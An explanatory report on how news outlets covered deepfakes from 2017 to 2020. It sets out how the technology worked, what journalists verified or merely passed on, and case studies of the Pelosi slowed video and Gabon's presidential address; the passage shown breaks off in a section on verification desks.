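# How News Coverage of Deepfakes Shaped Beliefs About AI, and What the Election Forecasts Got Wrong

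## What is a deepfake, and what does it mean for a newsroom to verify something?

A deepfake is a video, audio recording or image made or altered with machine learning so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. The word began as the username of a Reddit member. According to VICE, he started posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces on the performers' bodies in late 2017, and VICE's technology site, Motherboard, ran the first in-depth article about him that December. Over the next three years news organisations introduced the public to the technology, and many of their reports warned that fake videos of politicians would disrupt elections. To judge whether the warnings were sound, and whether journalists' habits of checking affected how far people believed them, we first need to know what the tools could do at the time and what it means to check a statement about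 them.

### Deepfakes and cheapfakes

Definitions of "deepfake" vary. Bateman (2020), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*, calls it a slang term with no agreed technical definition and reserves it for video and audio. *Synthetic Media & Deepfakes*, a primer from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), also counts still images and asks whether a clip has to deceive anyone to qualify. Its example is a 2019 video in which the footballer David Beckham appears to speak nine languages to spread facts about malaria. Nobody meant the video to mislead, but people still widely call it a deepfake because of how it was made.

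A cheapfake is misleading media made with ordinary editing, such as slowing, cutting or relabelling real footage, without machine learning. In November 2018 the White House tweeted a clip of an intern trying to take the microphone from the CNN reporter Jim Acosta as he questioned President Trump. An expert determined that the clip ran faster than real time, which made Acosta look more aggressive than he was, according to *Facebook's Zuckerberg is the focus of latest doctored video*, a 2019 Associated Press story that KSL carried.

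The Zuckerberg video in that headline was a deepfake. It appeared on Instagram in June 2019 and showed the head of Facebook declaring that "whoever controls the data, controls the future" (quoted in Warner, 2019, *Deepfake Video of Mark Zuckerberg Goes Viral*, Fortune). An actor supplied the voice, and software from the company Canny matched the face to it. Unlike Acosta's clip, which shows a real event at the wrong speed, it shows a speech that Zuckerberg never gave. Reporters nevertheless covered it together with a cheapfake, the slowed-down video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi from three weeks earlier, and a reader could easily have thought the same technology produced both.

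### How the early methods worked

Most early deepfakes were face swaps made with an autoencoder, a simple neural network with two halves. The encoder compresses a picture into a short code, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that code. Training adjusts both halves to make the rebuilt picture as close as possible to the original. *MesoNet* (Afchar, Nozick and colleagues, 2018) describes a version that compresses a 64-by-64-pixel image of a face in three colours (12,288 numbers) into a code of 1,024 numbers.

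To put B's face on A's body, the maker gathers many pictures of both people, lines the faces up, and trains one autoencoder for each person. The trick is that the two share a single encoder while each keeps its own decoder. Since the encoder has to serve both faces, the code tends to hold what varies from picture to picture for either of them: lighting, position, expression. Each decoder supplies the fixed features of its own person. The maker then takes a frame of A, runs it through the shared encoder, and decodes it with B's decoder:

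$$\text{new face} = D_B(E(x_A))$$

The program produces B's face with A's expression. It repeats this for every frame, warps the new face back into place, trims it with a mask and smooths the edges. The maker doesn't need pictures of A and B in matching poses, which helps explain why hobbyists could make deepfakes with whatever footage they found online.

Compression loses fine detail, so the swapped faces came out slightly blurred, and anything that passed in front of the face could leave a smear or a doubled outline. In *Celeb-DF*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) also listed visible splice lines, mismatched colours and flicker, and judged that fakes of this quality could hardly convince anyone. They then built better ones, with faces 256 pixels square. A more important limit for politics is that a face swap changes who seems to be in the picture but leaves the sound alone, so a forger who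 wanted a candidate to appear to confess to something would still need to imitate the candidate's voice.

Lip-syncing starts with audio. The best-known early system, described in *Synthesizing Obama* (Suwajanakorn, Seitz and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, 2017), took a recording of Barack Obama's voice and produced a video of him speaking those words. A neural network turned the audio into mouth shapes, each defined by 18 points around the lips. The network produced each shape 200 milliseconds late so that it could use the sound that followed, because a mouth often opens before the word begins. A second program searched stock footage for frames with similar mouth shapes and merged them into an image of the lower face, using a frame that a person had picked by hand to sharpen the teeth. The system then adjusted the timing of an existing Obama video so that his head went still when his speech paused,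 and blended the new mouth and jaw into it.

The method depended on the footage available of Obama, whose 17 hours of weekly addresses were well lit, filmed facing the camera, and in the public domain. The team trained on 14 of those hours, and the lip-sync was noticeably better than with seven. They used only Obama's own recorded words, and Seitz said in a University of Washington (2017) press release that the system could not make an Obama video from another person's speech.

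Other groups were already removing parts of that limit. Chung, Jamaludin and Zisserman (2017), in *You said that?*, needed only still images of a face and an audio clip, because their model had learned from tens of hours of video of other people. Kumar, Sotelo and colleagues (2018), in *ObamaNet*, joined a speech synthesiser to a lip-sync network to turn typed sentences into Obama videos with sound. Realism was harder to achieve with so little footage. *Iterative Text-based Editing of Talking-heads Using Neural Retargeting* (2020) compares its output with that of a 2019 method that worked from a single frame, and reports that the older method lacked natural head motion and could warp the background. With three minutes of footage, the 2020 system matched the lip-sync of *Synthesizing Obama*.

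Voice cloning supplies the missing sound. *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the Chinese company Baidu, started with a synthesiser that had learned to read text aloud from 820 hours of recordings of 2,484 speakers. Such a model represents each voice as a short list of numbers that captures pitch, accent and pace, so cloning a new voice largely means finding the right list. One method adjusted the list, or the whole model, until its speech matched a few recordings of the new speaker. The other trained a separate network to estimate the list directly from the audio, which made cloning take only seconds but gave a slightly less faithful voice. Both methods needed only a few minutes of speech, or even a few seconds, whereas a synthesiser built for one speaker could require about 20 hours.

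The face swap was the main kind of deepfake amateurs could make. FakeApp, which Reddit users released in January 2018, let them do it without coding. Its anonymous developer told Motherboard that anyone with the right graphics card could make a swap from one or two good videos in 8 to 12 hours, and Rolling Stone's *Face-Swapping Porn* repeated the claim. Journalists who tried it found it harder. Poynter (2019), the journalism institute, reported that its own attempt had failed miserably. Lee (2019) spent two weeks and $552 putting the face of a Star Trek android on Zuckerberg for the Ars Technica article *I created my own deepfake*, and The Daily Dot (2019) called the result "less-than-perfect". The developer and Lee may both have been right about how hard it is, since a clip that is good enough for a porn forum may not be good enough elsewhere.

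| Method, around 2018 | Recordings of the target | Computing time | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap | One or two good videos (FakeApp's developer); hours of video (Lee) | 8 to 12 hours with a suitable graphics card (FakeApp's developer); several days on ordinary processors (Afchar and colleagues) | A patient amateur |
| Lip-sync, high quality | 17 hours (Suwajanakorn and colleagues) | Two weeks of preparation on ten machines, then two or three hours of training | A university laboratory |
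| Voice cloning | Seconds to minutes (Arık and colleagues) | Seconds to eight hours, once the general model exists | A corporate laboratory |

By 2026, most of what the table lists no longer applies to an ordinary user. ElevenLabs' product page *Creatify Aurora 2.0* advertises a talking video of a person made from one photograph and one audio clip, at resolutions up to 2K.

### What verification means

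In journalism, verification means confirming a claim before publishing it, or else telling the reader whose claim it is. *The Elements of Journalism*, a textbook by Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel, treats a discipline of verification as the core of the trade. In practice, reporters call the people concerned, ask for documents, look for independent witnesses, and name their sources so that readers can judge them.

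Reporters often cannot confirm a claim by the deadline, so they attribute it to its source instead. In a 1972 article on how newspaper reporters understood objectivity, the sociologist Gaye Tuchman imagined a senator who says that the United States has fallen behind the Soviet Union on a certain missile. A reporter has no way to check this by the evening but can confirm that the senator said it, which is true whether or not the gap exists. Tuchman thought reporters used attribution partly to protect themselves from blame.

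Recent studies of newsrooms and deepfakes mostly recommend traditional journalistic practice. Raemy and Puppis (2025), in *The impacts of deepfakes on journalism*, interviewed people at major Swiss news organisations and concluded that technical expertise matters but that newsrooms also need to return to professional norms. Bendahan Bitton, Ötting and colleagues (2026), in *Implications of deepfake technology for journalistic practice*, drew on 20 interviews with journalists and other experts and stressed traditional fact-checking skills. Both studies came years after the first wave of coverage, so they are better evidence for what the profession thinks it should do than for what reporters did in 2018.

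### Items, capability claims and forecasts

When a newsroom verifies a video, it checks whether that particular video is real, using evidence that already exists. A reporter can look for the original footage, ask the person who appears in it, or trace whoever posted it first. PolitiFact's *Zuckerberg video about 'billions of people's stolen data' is a deepfake* (Putterman, 2019) gave a firm verdict, and fact-checkers had already established that someone had deliberately slowed the Pelosi clip. Detection software was less reliable than its scores suggested. The detector that Afchar and colleagues built correctly classified more than 98% of the videos in their own collection, but when Li and colleagues tested existing detectors on their improved fakes a year later, most performed poorly.

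A capability claim concerns what the technology can do, for whom and at what cost. A newsroom can also check this the same day, by reading the technical paper, asking a researcher with no financial stake in it, or trying the technology, as Lee did. But headlines rarely specify how much footage or skill is needed, or how good the result has to be, and the truth of the claim depends on these details. "AI can make anyone say anything" was defensible in 2017 if a rough talking head made from a photograph counted, but false if the speaker had to look as convincing as the University of Washington's Obama. Capability claims also become outdated. The footage needed fell from 14 hours in 2017 to three minutes in 2020, a 280-fold drop, so a reporter who carefully checked the older figure and kept using it would have misled readers.

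Tuchman's senator made a claim about missiles, which someone could have counted, but a forecast has nothing to check it against on the day it is published. Axios' *A fake new world* (January 2018) went through the fakery on social media and added: "And just in time for 2020 campaigns, fake video." No reporter could have found out that week whether fake video would matter in 2020. A reporter can check whether the expert really made the forecast, what the expert knows, how earlier forecasts turned out, and how likely the expert thinks the event is. The reporter can also ask for a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true. For deepfakes, the rule might say whether one clip with a few thousand views would count, or whether it would have to change votes. But the verification norm requires only that the expert really made the forecast. "Experts warn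 that deepfakes will disrupt the election" is accurate if experts did warn of it, even if the election passes quietly.

A single news story could contain an openly fake demonstration clip, a researcher's remark about how easy such clips had become to make, and a warning about the next election. A newsroom could follow its own rules for each and still leave readers thinking it had checked the warning as thoroughly as the clip, though this is a hypothesis that needs evidence from readers. Even if the researcher is right about how easy the clips are to make, the warning could be wrong, because someone would still have to want to make the fake, get it in front of voters and have them believe it.

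### Timeline, December 2017 to November 2020

- 11 December 2017: Motherboard publishes Cole (2017), *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F\*\*ked*, on a video with the face of the actress Gal Gadot.
- Mid-January 2018: Reddit users release FakeApp.
- 4 March 2018: The New York Times runs *Here Come the Fake Videos, Too* (2018), whose writer tries a face swap on himself.
- 17 April 2018: BuzzFeed and Monkeypaw Productions release a fake Obama video, a date that Scientific American's *Clicks, Lies and Videotape* gives.
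- 7 November 2018: The White House tweets the Acosta clip, the day after the US midterm elections.
- 7 January 2019: Soldiers in Gabon attempt a coup, a week after a New Year video of President Ali Bongo that some of his opponents call a deepfake.
- May 2019: The slowed-down Pelosi video spreads, and Facebook declines to remove it.
- 13 June 2019: A US House committee holds a hearing on deepfakes, in the same week as the Zuckerberg video.
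- 1 September 2019: A Texas law against deceptive election deepfakes takes effect.
- 3 October 2019: California's governor signs a law against deceptive recordings of candidates in the 60 days before an election.
- January 2020: Facebook announces a ban on certain misleading deepfakes.
- February 2020: India's ruling party circulates lip-synced videos of the politician Manoj Tiwari before the Delhi election.
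- 3 November 2020: The United States votes, and Joe Biden defeats Donald Trump.

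## What did news reports from 2017 to 2020 say AI could do?

In the Motherboard article that introduced deepfakes to the public in December 2017, Cole described a crude video in which the body was not Gal Gadot's and the face was "barely her own". She also predicted that anyone would soon be able to easily make believable videos of people doing and saying things they never did. Over the next three years, news reports focused more on the predicted technology than on the technology people were using.

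### From pornography to politics

Journalists disagreed about how realistic the Gadot clip was. TNW's *AI creates fake celebrity porn for Redditors to fap to* (2017), published a day after Cole's article, said that such clips would not fool a discerning viewer, though they hinted at a terrifying future. In 404 Media's *Subtlefakes*, a journalist who worked at Vice when the clip appeared later recalled it as "shockingly realistic for the time".

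Motherboard's next big story was about FakeApp. Journalism Design's *Deepfakes Chronologie* dates it to 24 January 2018 and gives the headline, which ended "Everyone Is Making AI-Generated Fake Porn Now". Other outlets repeated different parts of the story. Engadget's *Fake porn is the new fake news, and the internet isn't ready* (2018) included the developer's hope that users would one day swap a face by pressing a single button. Jezebel's *Creeps Are Making AI-Generated Porn Using Celeb Faces* included the caveat that people who looked closely could still spot a fake. Sophos News (2018), a security company's blog, relayed an ethicist's view that fakes would become impossible to tell from real video. The developer told The Register that Reddit users made new material every day that looked "completely real", but he was describing his own program.

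News reports linked deepfakes to politics within weeks. "Fake news" had been a common worry since the 2016 US election, and Engadget's headline tied the new videos to it. Cole told NPR (2018) that celebrities, porn performers and politicians were easy targets because so many pictures of them were public. Reddit banned the forum on 7 February 2018. DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* listed Michelle Obama among the women whose faces the forum's users had used.

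BuzzFeed's fake Obama video followed in April. Resnick (2018), in *Deepfakes and Fake Media are Coming for our Memories*, reported in Vox that BuzzFeed had made it with FakeApp, the tool behind the celebrity pornography, by putting the mouth of the director Jordan Peele into old footage of Obama. He called the general technique "uncannily real". Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson (2021), in *Conjecturing fearful futures*, found that the video quickly led journalists to write about political consequences, and that stories surged in mid-June 2019 around the hearing in the US House of Representatives.

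Cole objected to the shift as it happened. Her 2018 Vice essay, *Deepfakes were created as a way to own women's bodies*, described how a later panic about news and politics had drawn attention away from the pornography. Fake pornography returned to the headlines only at the end of June 2019, with an app called DeepNude that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Cole reported critically on the app on 27 June, and within a day traffic had knocked its website offline.

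### What researchers found in the coverage

Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson, two journalism scholars, made the most detailed study of this coverage. They searched the Nexis UK news database for English-language stories from 1 January 2018 to 1 July 2019 that used the word "deepfake" at least three times and were at least 500 words long. The search returned 648 stories, and 387 were left after they removed duplicates, press releases, student newspapers and irrelevant items. Of these, 226 (58%) came from US outlets and 71 (18%) from British ones. Both scholars read the stories several times, agreed on the main themes and coded every story for those themes.

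Researchers sorted the coverage into fears of what could happen, assumptions behind the fears, and ideas for preventing it. Most stories included the fears that powerful "bad actors" would use fake videos against democracies and that nobody would trust recordings any more. These fears rested on the assumption that ordinary people could not judge what they saw. One columnist in Canada's Globe and Mail wrote that "your dumbbell, Facebook-loving cousin" had a new weapon. Only a few stories celebrated creative uses, such as putting dead actors into films.

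Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson give no percentages for the themes, so "most stories" rests on their reading of the coverage. They also excluded highly technical accounts of how people make deepfakes because those did not discuss society or politics, which probably made the remaining stories look more speculative than the full coverage was. They found concern about pornography in many stories throughout the period but chose to study the civic and journalistic side, so their study doesn't show how much space each received.

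Two other studies treated pornography as one part of the news coverage. Gosse and Burkell, of Western University in Canada, found that news articles presented four problems with deepfakes: they were too easy to make and distribute, they created false beliefs, they undermined the political process, and they included sexual content that the people shown had not agreed to. In *Whose dystopia is it anyway?*, Yadlin-Segal and Oppenheim (2021) found three story lines in journalism from around the world: deepfakes destabilise a shared sense of reality, enable the abuse and harassment of women, and blur the line between real and fake.

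The coverage did include women, but Mahr cites both studies as evidence that journalists often put misinformation and democracy ahead of sexual abuse. The studies' categories also suggest this, since in each study one concerns sexual abuse and the rest mostly concern deception or trust. A list of themes doesn't show how much coverage each received, though, so settling the question would require counting stories by topic.

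### Conjectured specificity

Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson built their main idea on an older study of news about the future, in which Motti Neiger sorted 18 years of Israeli headlines by how speculative they were. He called the most speculative kind, which imagines what might follow from an uncertain event, the "conjectured future". He found that newspapers seldom used it because it came too close to science fiction. Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson found it throughout the deepfake coverage. They used the term "conjectured specificity" for the way reporters, who had almost no real cases of political deepfakes, described imagined ones in detail.

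In February 2019 The Times of London asked readers to imagine a fake recording of Donald Trump authorising a nuclear strike on North Korea, posted to social media. The Irish Examiner suggested in November 2018 that a deepfake could make a conspiracy theory like "Pizzagate" more credible and set families and parties against each other. (Pizzagate was the false story that Hillary Clinton's circle ran a child sex ring from a Washington pizzeria.) In May 2019 The Statesman described a scandalous fake video going online just before the polls opened. Several newsrooms made their own deepfakes to show readers the danger.

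Invented examples can show readers with no technical background what a voice clone is, and emergency planners write scenarios all the time. But a scenario contains several claims, and the reporter may have evidence for only one of them. In the scenario about a strike on North Korea, the recording was plausible, because by early 2019 a corporate laboratory could clone a voice from a few minutes of speech. The scenario also requires people to believe the recording and act before Washington denies it, and advances in voice cloning are not evidence that they would do either. The Pizzagate example has a different weakness, which is that the theory spread widely without any fake video, so it is unclear how much worse a video would have made it.

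Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson think these stories helped journalists defend their standing, because a world full of convincing fakes needs professionals who check things. They cite the Washington Post, which argued in September 2018 that quality outlets should emphasise how carefully they vet video. They also note that the academics whom reporters quoted stood to gain from bleak predictions, and they name Hany Farid, a specialist in detecting fakes, as an especially frequent source. They based this interpretation on published stories and did not test it with interviews. The same evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that reporters were repeating the scenarios that experts and politicians described to them.

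### Four claims about the technology

News reports repeatedly claimed that deepfakes were easy to make, that viewers could not tell them from real video, that nobody could reliably detect them, and that they would soon be everywhere.

The claim that anyone could make a deepfake was an exaggeration in early 2018 and had become partly true by the middle of 2019. Cafolla (2018) reported in *The crackdown on AI-assisted fake porn is starting* that FakeApp took hours to process one brief clip. By August, Vice's *"Deepfake" videos like that Gal Gadot porn are only getting more convincing* (2018) said that "just about anyone can be in almost anything". The best evidence on the tools comes from *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a survey by Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection. Deeptrace searched the open web for software and services in June and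 July 2019 and judged many of the downloadable programs unsuitable for amateurs, since users needed to know some programming and own a powerful graphics processor. People without those could pay a service instead.

| Route, mid-2019 | What the customer or maker needed | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable face-swap software | Often programming knowledge and a powerful graphics processor | Free for open-source code | Face-swap video |
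| Online service | On one site, 250 photos of the target and two days' wait | From $2.99 | Custom deepfake video |
| Individual sellers | Money and a forum or marketplace account | $30 a video; $10 per 50 words of speech | Face swap or cloned voice |
| DeepNude | One photo of a woman and 30 seconds | Free with a large watermark, $50 with a small one | Fake nude still image |

The survey did not test the quality of the output people paid for, Ajder told IEEE Spectrum in *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. He noted that all the deepfake pornography sites carried advertising, which implies that the results were profitable. This is reasonable evidence about pornography, but little evidence about whether $30 would buy a convincing fake of a politician confessing. The clearest example of deepfakes being easy to make was DeepNude, which worked only on women because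 its developers had trained it on pictures of women.

News coverage strayed furthest from the evidence when it described how realistic deepfakes were. A writer in the New York Times wrote in October 2018 that it would soon be "impossible, literally, to tell what is real from what is invented". A year later, Fortune (2019) described the vast majority of deepfakes in circulation as obvious fakes. Siddharth Garg, a researcher at New York University, told IEEE Spectrum that people had to choose to suspend disbelief to believe a face-swap video, and that viewers of pornography were happy to do so. *Celeb-DF* showed that a careful team could make much better fakes than those in circulation, which helps explain the gap between the coverage and the evidence. Readers were told that anyone could make convincing deepfakes, but according to IEEE Spectrum, most media coverage focused on seamless videos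 from leading academic laboratories, whose code the public could not get. Siwei Lyu, a forensics researcher then at the State University of New York, said his group never published its code because it was too dangerous.

These are experts' opinions about quality, and a test of ordinary viewers would be better evidence. Realism may also matter less than the coverage suggested. Kevin Roose of the New York Times argued in March 2018 that people would share fakes that suited their politics and dismiss those that didn't. The slowed-down Pelosi video, which was made without AI, fits his argument. It got more than 2.2 million views in 48 hours on one popular Facebook page, according to Ajder and colleagues, and commenters called her drunk.

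News reports disagreed about whether software could detect deepfakes. The Vice report of August 2018 found "no clear solution", while noting that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would spend more than $28 million on detection that year. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* (2019) suggested that AI itself might be the best hope. A witness at the House hearing compared detection to monitoring every bumblebee in America. The technical record supports a narrower claim, that detectors did well on familiar fakes and badly on better ones, as Li and colleagues had found. Most of the research was also very new. At a 2020 journalism conference, a speaker on the panel in ISOJ's *How to fight deepfake cheapfake videos* (2021) showed a slide of detection papers, all from 2019 and 2020. Facebook had by then put up $10 million for a detection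 contest, and *Deepfakes Go Mainstream*, a review of 2019, predicted a game of cat and mouse.

The bumblebee comparison is about scale, and the pessimists were right that no platform could scan everything people uploaded. A reporter checking one suspicious clip has an easier job. Stories that said only that deepfakes were undetectable didn't distinguish between these two problems.

In October 2018, Britain's Daily Star put a date on the prediction that deepfakes would soon be everywhere: "Point of no return for world just TWO YEARS away". It is hard to say what would have counted as passing that point. Ajder and colleagues found 14,678 deepfake videos online in the summer of 2019, up 84% from 7,964 in December 2018, about seven months earlier. At that pace the total would double roughly every eight months. Their appendix explains how they made the later count but not the earlier one, so part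 of the rise could come from better searching, but the trend was still steeply upward. Most of the growth was in videos that weren't political.

### What the deepfakes actually were

Ajder and colleagues classed 96% of the 14,678 videos as pornography. Nine websites devoted to deepfake pornography hosted 13,254 of them, and mainstream pornography sites hosted another 802. The remaining 622 were not pornographic. On the five largest dedicated sites, everyone they could identify in the videos was a woman, 99% worked in entertainment, and a quarter were South Korean pop singers. Four of the dedicated sites had drawn more than 134 million views in total.

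Politicians made up 12% of the people in deepfakes on the 14 YouTube channels the team analysed. If the same share held for all 622 non-pornographic videos, there would have been about 75 deepfakes of politicians on the sites they searched, compared with more than 14,000 pornographic ones. This estimate is rough, but pornographic deepfakes would still far outnumber those of politicians even if the real figure were several times larger.

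The non-pornographic share could be somewhat larger, because the method favoured pornography. The team found videos by searching for the word "deepfake" and following links from deepfake forums, and on YouTube they looked only at channels that specialised in deepfakes. People who want to pass off a fake as genuine don't label it. The team also left out Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, where political clips tend to spread, and nearly all the sites they used were in English. The survey is therefore good evidence only about deepfakes that people made and shared openly. Even so, the team would have had to miss some 13,400 non-pornographic videos for the two kinds to be equal in number. The count may also have missed private victims, such as the ordinary women in The Philadelphia Inquirer's story, because the team identified people in the videos by matching names to Wikidata, a public database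 that covers mainly well-known people.

Journalists widely reported the 96% figure when the survey came out on 7 October 2019, and some used it to correct earlier coverage. According to SouthGATV's *The number of deepfake videos online is spiking. Most are porn*, much of the coverage had been about information warfare in politics, while the more immediate problem was pornography. Ajder told Tech Times (2019) that the debate was "all about the politics or fraud" and that people were forgetting a harm that was already happening.

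Other outlets emphasised politics in their coverage of the same report. Rappler's *Porn, politics are key targets in ‘deepfakes’* (2019) gave the two equal billing in its headline, and DW's *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise* (2019) opened by saying that use of the technology was creating real-world political crises. Deeptrace had encouraged this. In the report's foreword, which Patrini (2019) also published separately as *Mapping the deepfake landscape*, Deeptrace's founder presented two cases as perhaps the most powerful signs that deepfakes were already destabilising politics: the New Year video of Gabon's president and a sex tape in Malaysia that allegedly showed a government minister. Yet the report states that forensic experts found no sign of manipulation in either video, and its more careful conclusion attributes the damage to *awareness* of deepfakes. DW's opening would have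 led readers to think that fake videos had caused two crises, when the videos were probably real and the suspicion that they were fake had caused the crises.

*The tensions of deepfakes* (Jacobsen and Simpson, 2023) quotes the media scholar Graham Meikle, who observed that people mostly used the technology for non-consensual pornography and mostly imagined its use in politics and news. The political stories weren't necessarily wrong, since a count of existing videos measures only present use, and one well-timed fake of a candidate could in principle do more public damage than thousands of obscure clips. Editors may also have thought that a threat to an election concerned every reader. But the election warnings were forecasts with no cases behind them, while reporters could already have investigated thousands of cases of sexual abuse. The proportion of deepfakes that are pornographic has hardly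 changed since then. Mahr cites a 2023 count by the site Security Hero that put it at 98% of deepfake videos online.

### Reporters who doubted the threat

Some journalists did tell readers that the danger was smaller or different. The Observer pointed out in June 2019 that people had long misled each other by selectively editing real footage. In October 2019, IEEE Spectrum's reporter wrote that rumours of deepfakes had largely outpaced their actual use and that cheapfakes were a more common problem in politics, and quoted Garg calling the apocalypse "a little overhyped". But in the same article, Lyu expected the danger to arrive once makers could animate a person's whole body, and everyone the reporter spoke to thought that such tools would eventually reach the public.

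Coverage of cheapfakes could also add to the confusion. After the Pelosi video, the Future of Privacy Forum complained in *Digital Deep Fakes* that the media were calling doctored clips "deepfakes" because they assumed AI had made them all. A reader who believed the label would have wrongly thought that the Pelosi video, the most famous political fake of 2019, was made with machine learning.

In May 2020 the political scientist Andrew Chadwick and a colleague summarised their deepfake experiment for the Washington Post. In a note on his website, *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Chadwick (2020) wrote that the newspaper's editors had replaced the headline moments before publication without asking, and that the new one "somewhat misrepresents our findings". He advised people to ignore the headline and read the article, which he considered accurate.

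## Which claims about deepfakes did newsrooms check, and which did they pass on?

An editor can undo careful reporting by rewriting its headline, as Chadwick found at the Washington Post. The reporting itself was often good, though, and it was best when journalists had a specific video to examine.

### The Pelosi video

On 22 May 2019 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told a Washington conference about a meeting that President Trump had walked out of. A Facebook page called Politics WatchDog posted a clip of about three minutes from the speech, in which she seemed to slur her words. Reporters could easily check the clip because the broadcaster C-SPAN had filmed the speech.

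The Washington Post published its findings the next day. Its journalists and outside researchers estimated that the clip ran at about 75% of its original speed (Harwell, 2019, titled *'Sexist' videos edited to make Nancy Pelosi look drunk go viral* in the Independent). Slowing a recording also deepens the voice, and someone seemed to have corrected the pitch so that Pelosi still sounded like herself. Reporters at the Associated Press (2019) compared the clip with C-SPAN's footage and agreed that someone had slowed it. Their colleagues who had followed the event said Pelosi had been coherent throughout.

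PolitiFact asked three forensics specialists about the clip for *Viral video of Nancy Pelosi slowed down her speech* (Valverde, 2019). Siwei Lyu found that the two soundtracks differed in frequency and that the Facebook one showed signs of stretching. Cole Whitecotton, of the University of Colorado Denver, heard the same kind of distortion. Matthew Stamm, of Drexel University, found duplicate frames, which are common in slowed video because the same footage has to fill more time. PolitiFact gave the clip its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire".

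The specialists told PolitiFact that it is harder to prove somebody altered a video on purpose, since poor streaming can also distort sound. The corrected pitch is better evidence of intent, because a bad connection is unlikely to slow a speech evenly and then restore the speaker's normal voice.

The one clear mistake was the Associated Press's figure for how much the clip had been slowed. Paraphrasing the expert Hany Farid, it wrote that someone had slowed the clip *by* 75%, while the Post wrote that it ran *at* 75% of normal speed. A minute of speech takes 80 seconds at 75% of normal speed, but four minutes when slowed by 75%, which would have fooled hardly anyone. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show House Speaker Pelosi Drunk As A Skunk* (2019), a fact-check for Facebook users, put the slowing at about 25%, which agrees with the Post. The Associated Press was right about what its own reporters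 had checked.

Reporters also distinguished the clip from a second one that Trump had tweeted, a Fox Business montage of moments when Pelosi stumbled over her words. PolitiFact compared the montage with other footage and found that nobody had altered her voice.

Newsrooms had more trouble with the word "deepfake", though several used it correctly. The presenter in PBS Wisconsin's *Why ‘deepfake’ videos are becoming more difficult to detect* called the Pelosi clip "something much less sophisticated than a deepfake", and Gizmodo's *Bullshit Viral Videos of Nancy Pelosi* said in its headline that fake content doesn't have to be a deepfake. But CBS News' *Doctored Nancy Pelosi video highlights threat of "deepfake" tech* told readers that the clip demonstrated the power of deepfakes, and two sentences later quoted Farid calling it "a pretty low tech fake".

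More often, reporters described the clip accurately and then turned to more advanced technology. CNN's account, in FOX6's *Fake 'Drunk Pelosi' videos spread on social media* (2019), noted that the "crudely edited" video came amid warnings from US intelligence agencies about more sophisticated manipulation. That is true, but the clip was evidence that a crude edit could reach millions of people, which if anything makes sophisticated tools look less necessary. Farid told the Post that low-tech fakes pointed to a "larger threat" of misinformation.

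### The Gabon video

The video of Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, was much harder to check because nobody had a second recording of the speech. Bongo had fallen ill abroad in the autumn of 2018, and his government said little about it until December, when the vice-president announced that the president had suffered a stroke. The date of the stroke is uncertain, as early news reports said October and the campaign group Internet Without Borders later gave 24 August. At New Year the government released an address by Bongo that was meant to show he was well.

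Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019) gives the fullest account of people's suspicions. Bruno Ben Moubamba, a politician who had twice run against Bongo, argued that the video was a deepfake because the president's face seemed immobile and his eyes moved out of time with his jaw. Other critics counted about 13 blinks in two minutes, less than half the usual rate. Lyu's group had reported in 2018 that early deepfakes blinked too little because few training photographs show people with closed eyes, and news outlets had repeated this as a tip for spotting fakes. The critics may have been using the tip, though nobody has shown this. A stroke can also stiffen a face, and the tip could not distinguish a stroke from a deepfake.

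In March 2019, Mother Jones consulted Farid and the detection company Deeptrace for their forensic expertise. Farid compared the address with other videos of Bongo and said "something doesn't look right", but he would not give a definite verdict. Deeptrace did not believe the video was a deepfake, but would not be definite either. Marc Ona Essangui, an activist who thought the government was hiding the state of Bongo's health, nevertheless believed the man on screen was Bongo and that a stroke could explain how he looked and spoke.

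By the autumn, Ajder and colleagues had reported that forensic analysis found no signs of manipulation, and MIT Technology Review repeated this in *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves*. That result is weak evidence by itself, because detectors did badly on fakes they had not been trained on. But Bongo's stroke accounts for the oddities in the video, and he later appeared in public, so the video was probably genuine.

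Forensic experts can reject a deepfake claim more confidently when they can explain the oddity that prompted it. In September 2025 social media users decided that a video of Trump was a deepfake, again amid rumours about a president's health. According to EBU Spotlight's *Trump video glitch triggers deepfake claims and health concerns*, Farid traced the glitches to morph cuts, an editing effect that smooths the join between two clips. Nobody had a similar explanation for Bongo's address, so doubts about it lasted for months.

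The attempted coup in Gabon came a week after the address. The Post's story on detection, which ISPR's *‘We are outgunned’* (2019) also reproduces, introduced the case with "Deepfakes have already made their appearance elsewhere", but then explained only that opponents had decried the video as a deepfake. *Deepfakes Go Mainstream* listed the technology as "implicated" in a Gabonese scandal. A Newsday columnist wrote that political foes had denounced the video as fake, prompting the attempted coup, but admitted that nobody knew whether it was fake.

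The soldiers' own words don't fit that story well. DW reported at the time that their leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, said the address "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to do his job. Internet Without Borders' *Gabon* also quotes their statement condemning those who were putting on show "a patient deprived of many of his physical and mental faculties". People who think a video is computer-generated don't usually complain that it exploits a sick man, so the plotters seem to have believed the recording was real and objected to what it showed.

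Some Gabonese did suspect a deepfake, and a local news site, Gabon Review, raised the question in January 2019. Others suspected that a lookalike had replaced the president, which his spokesman was denying by March, according to Africanews' *Gabon govt dismisses rumors president is cloned* (2019). The evidence suggests that a real video of an ill president added to a political crisis that was already under way, and that talk of deepfakes was one part of it. Even the careful version of the story, in which suspicion of a deepfake caused the crisis, goes beyond the evidence.

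### Verification desks

Newsrooms had started to prepare before either video appeared. In July 2018, Bryant reported for Stanford University, in *The universe of people trying to deceive journalists keeps expanding*, that newsrooms weren't ready for AI-made video and had little beyond the traditional methods of the previous few years.

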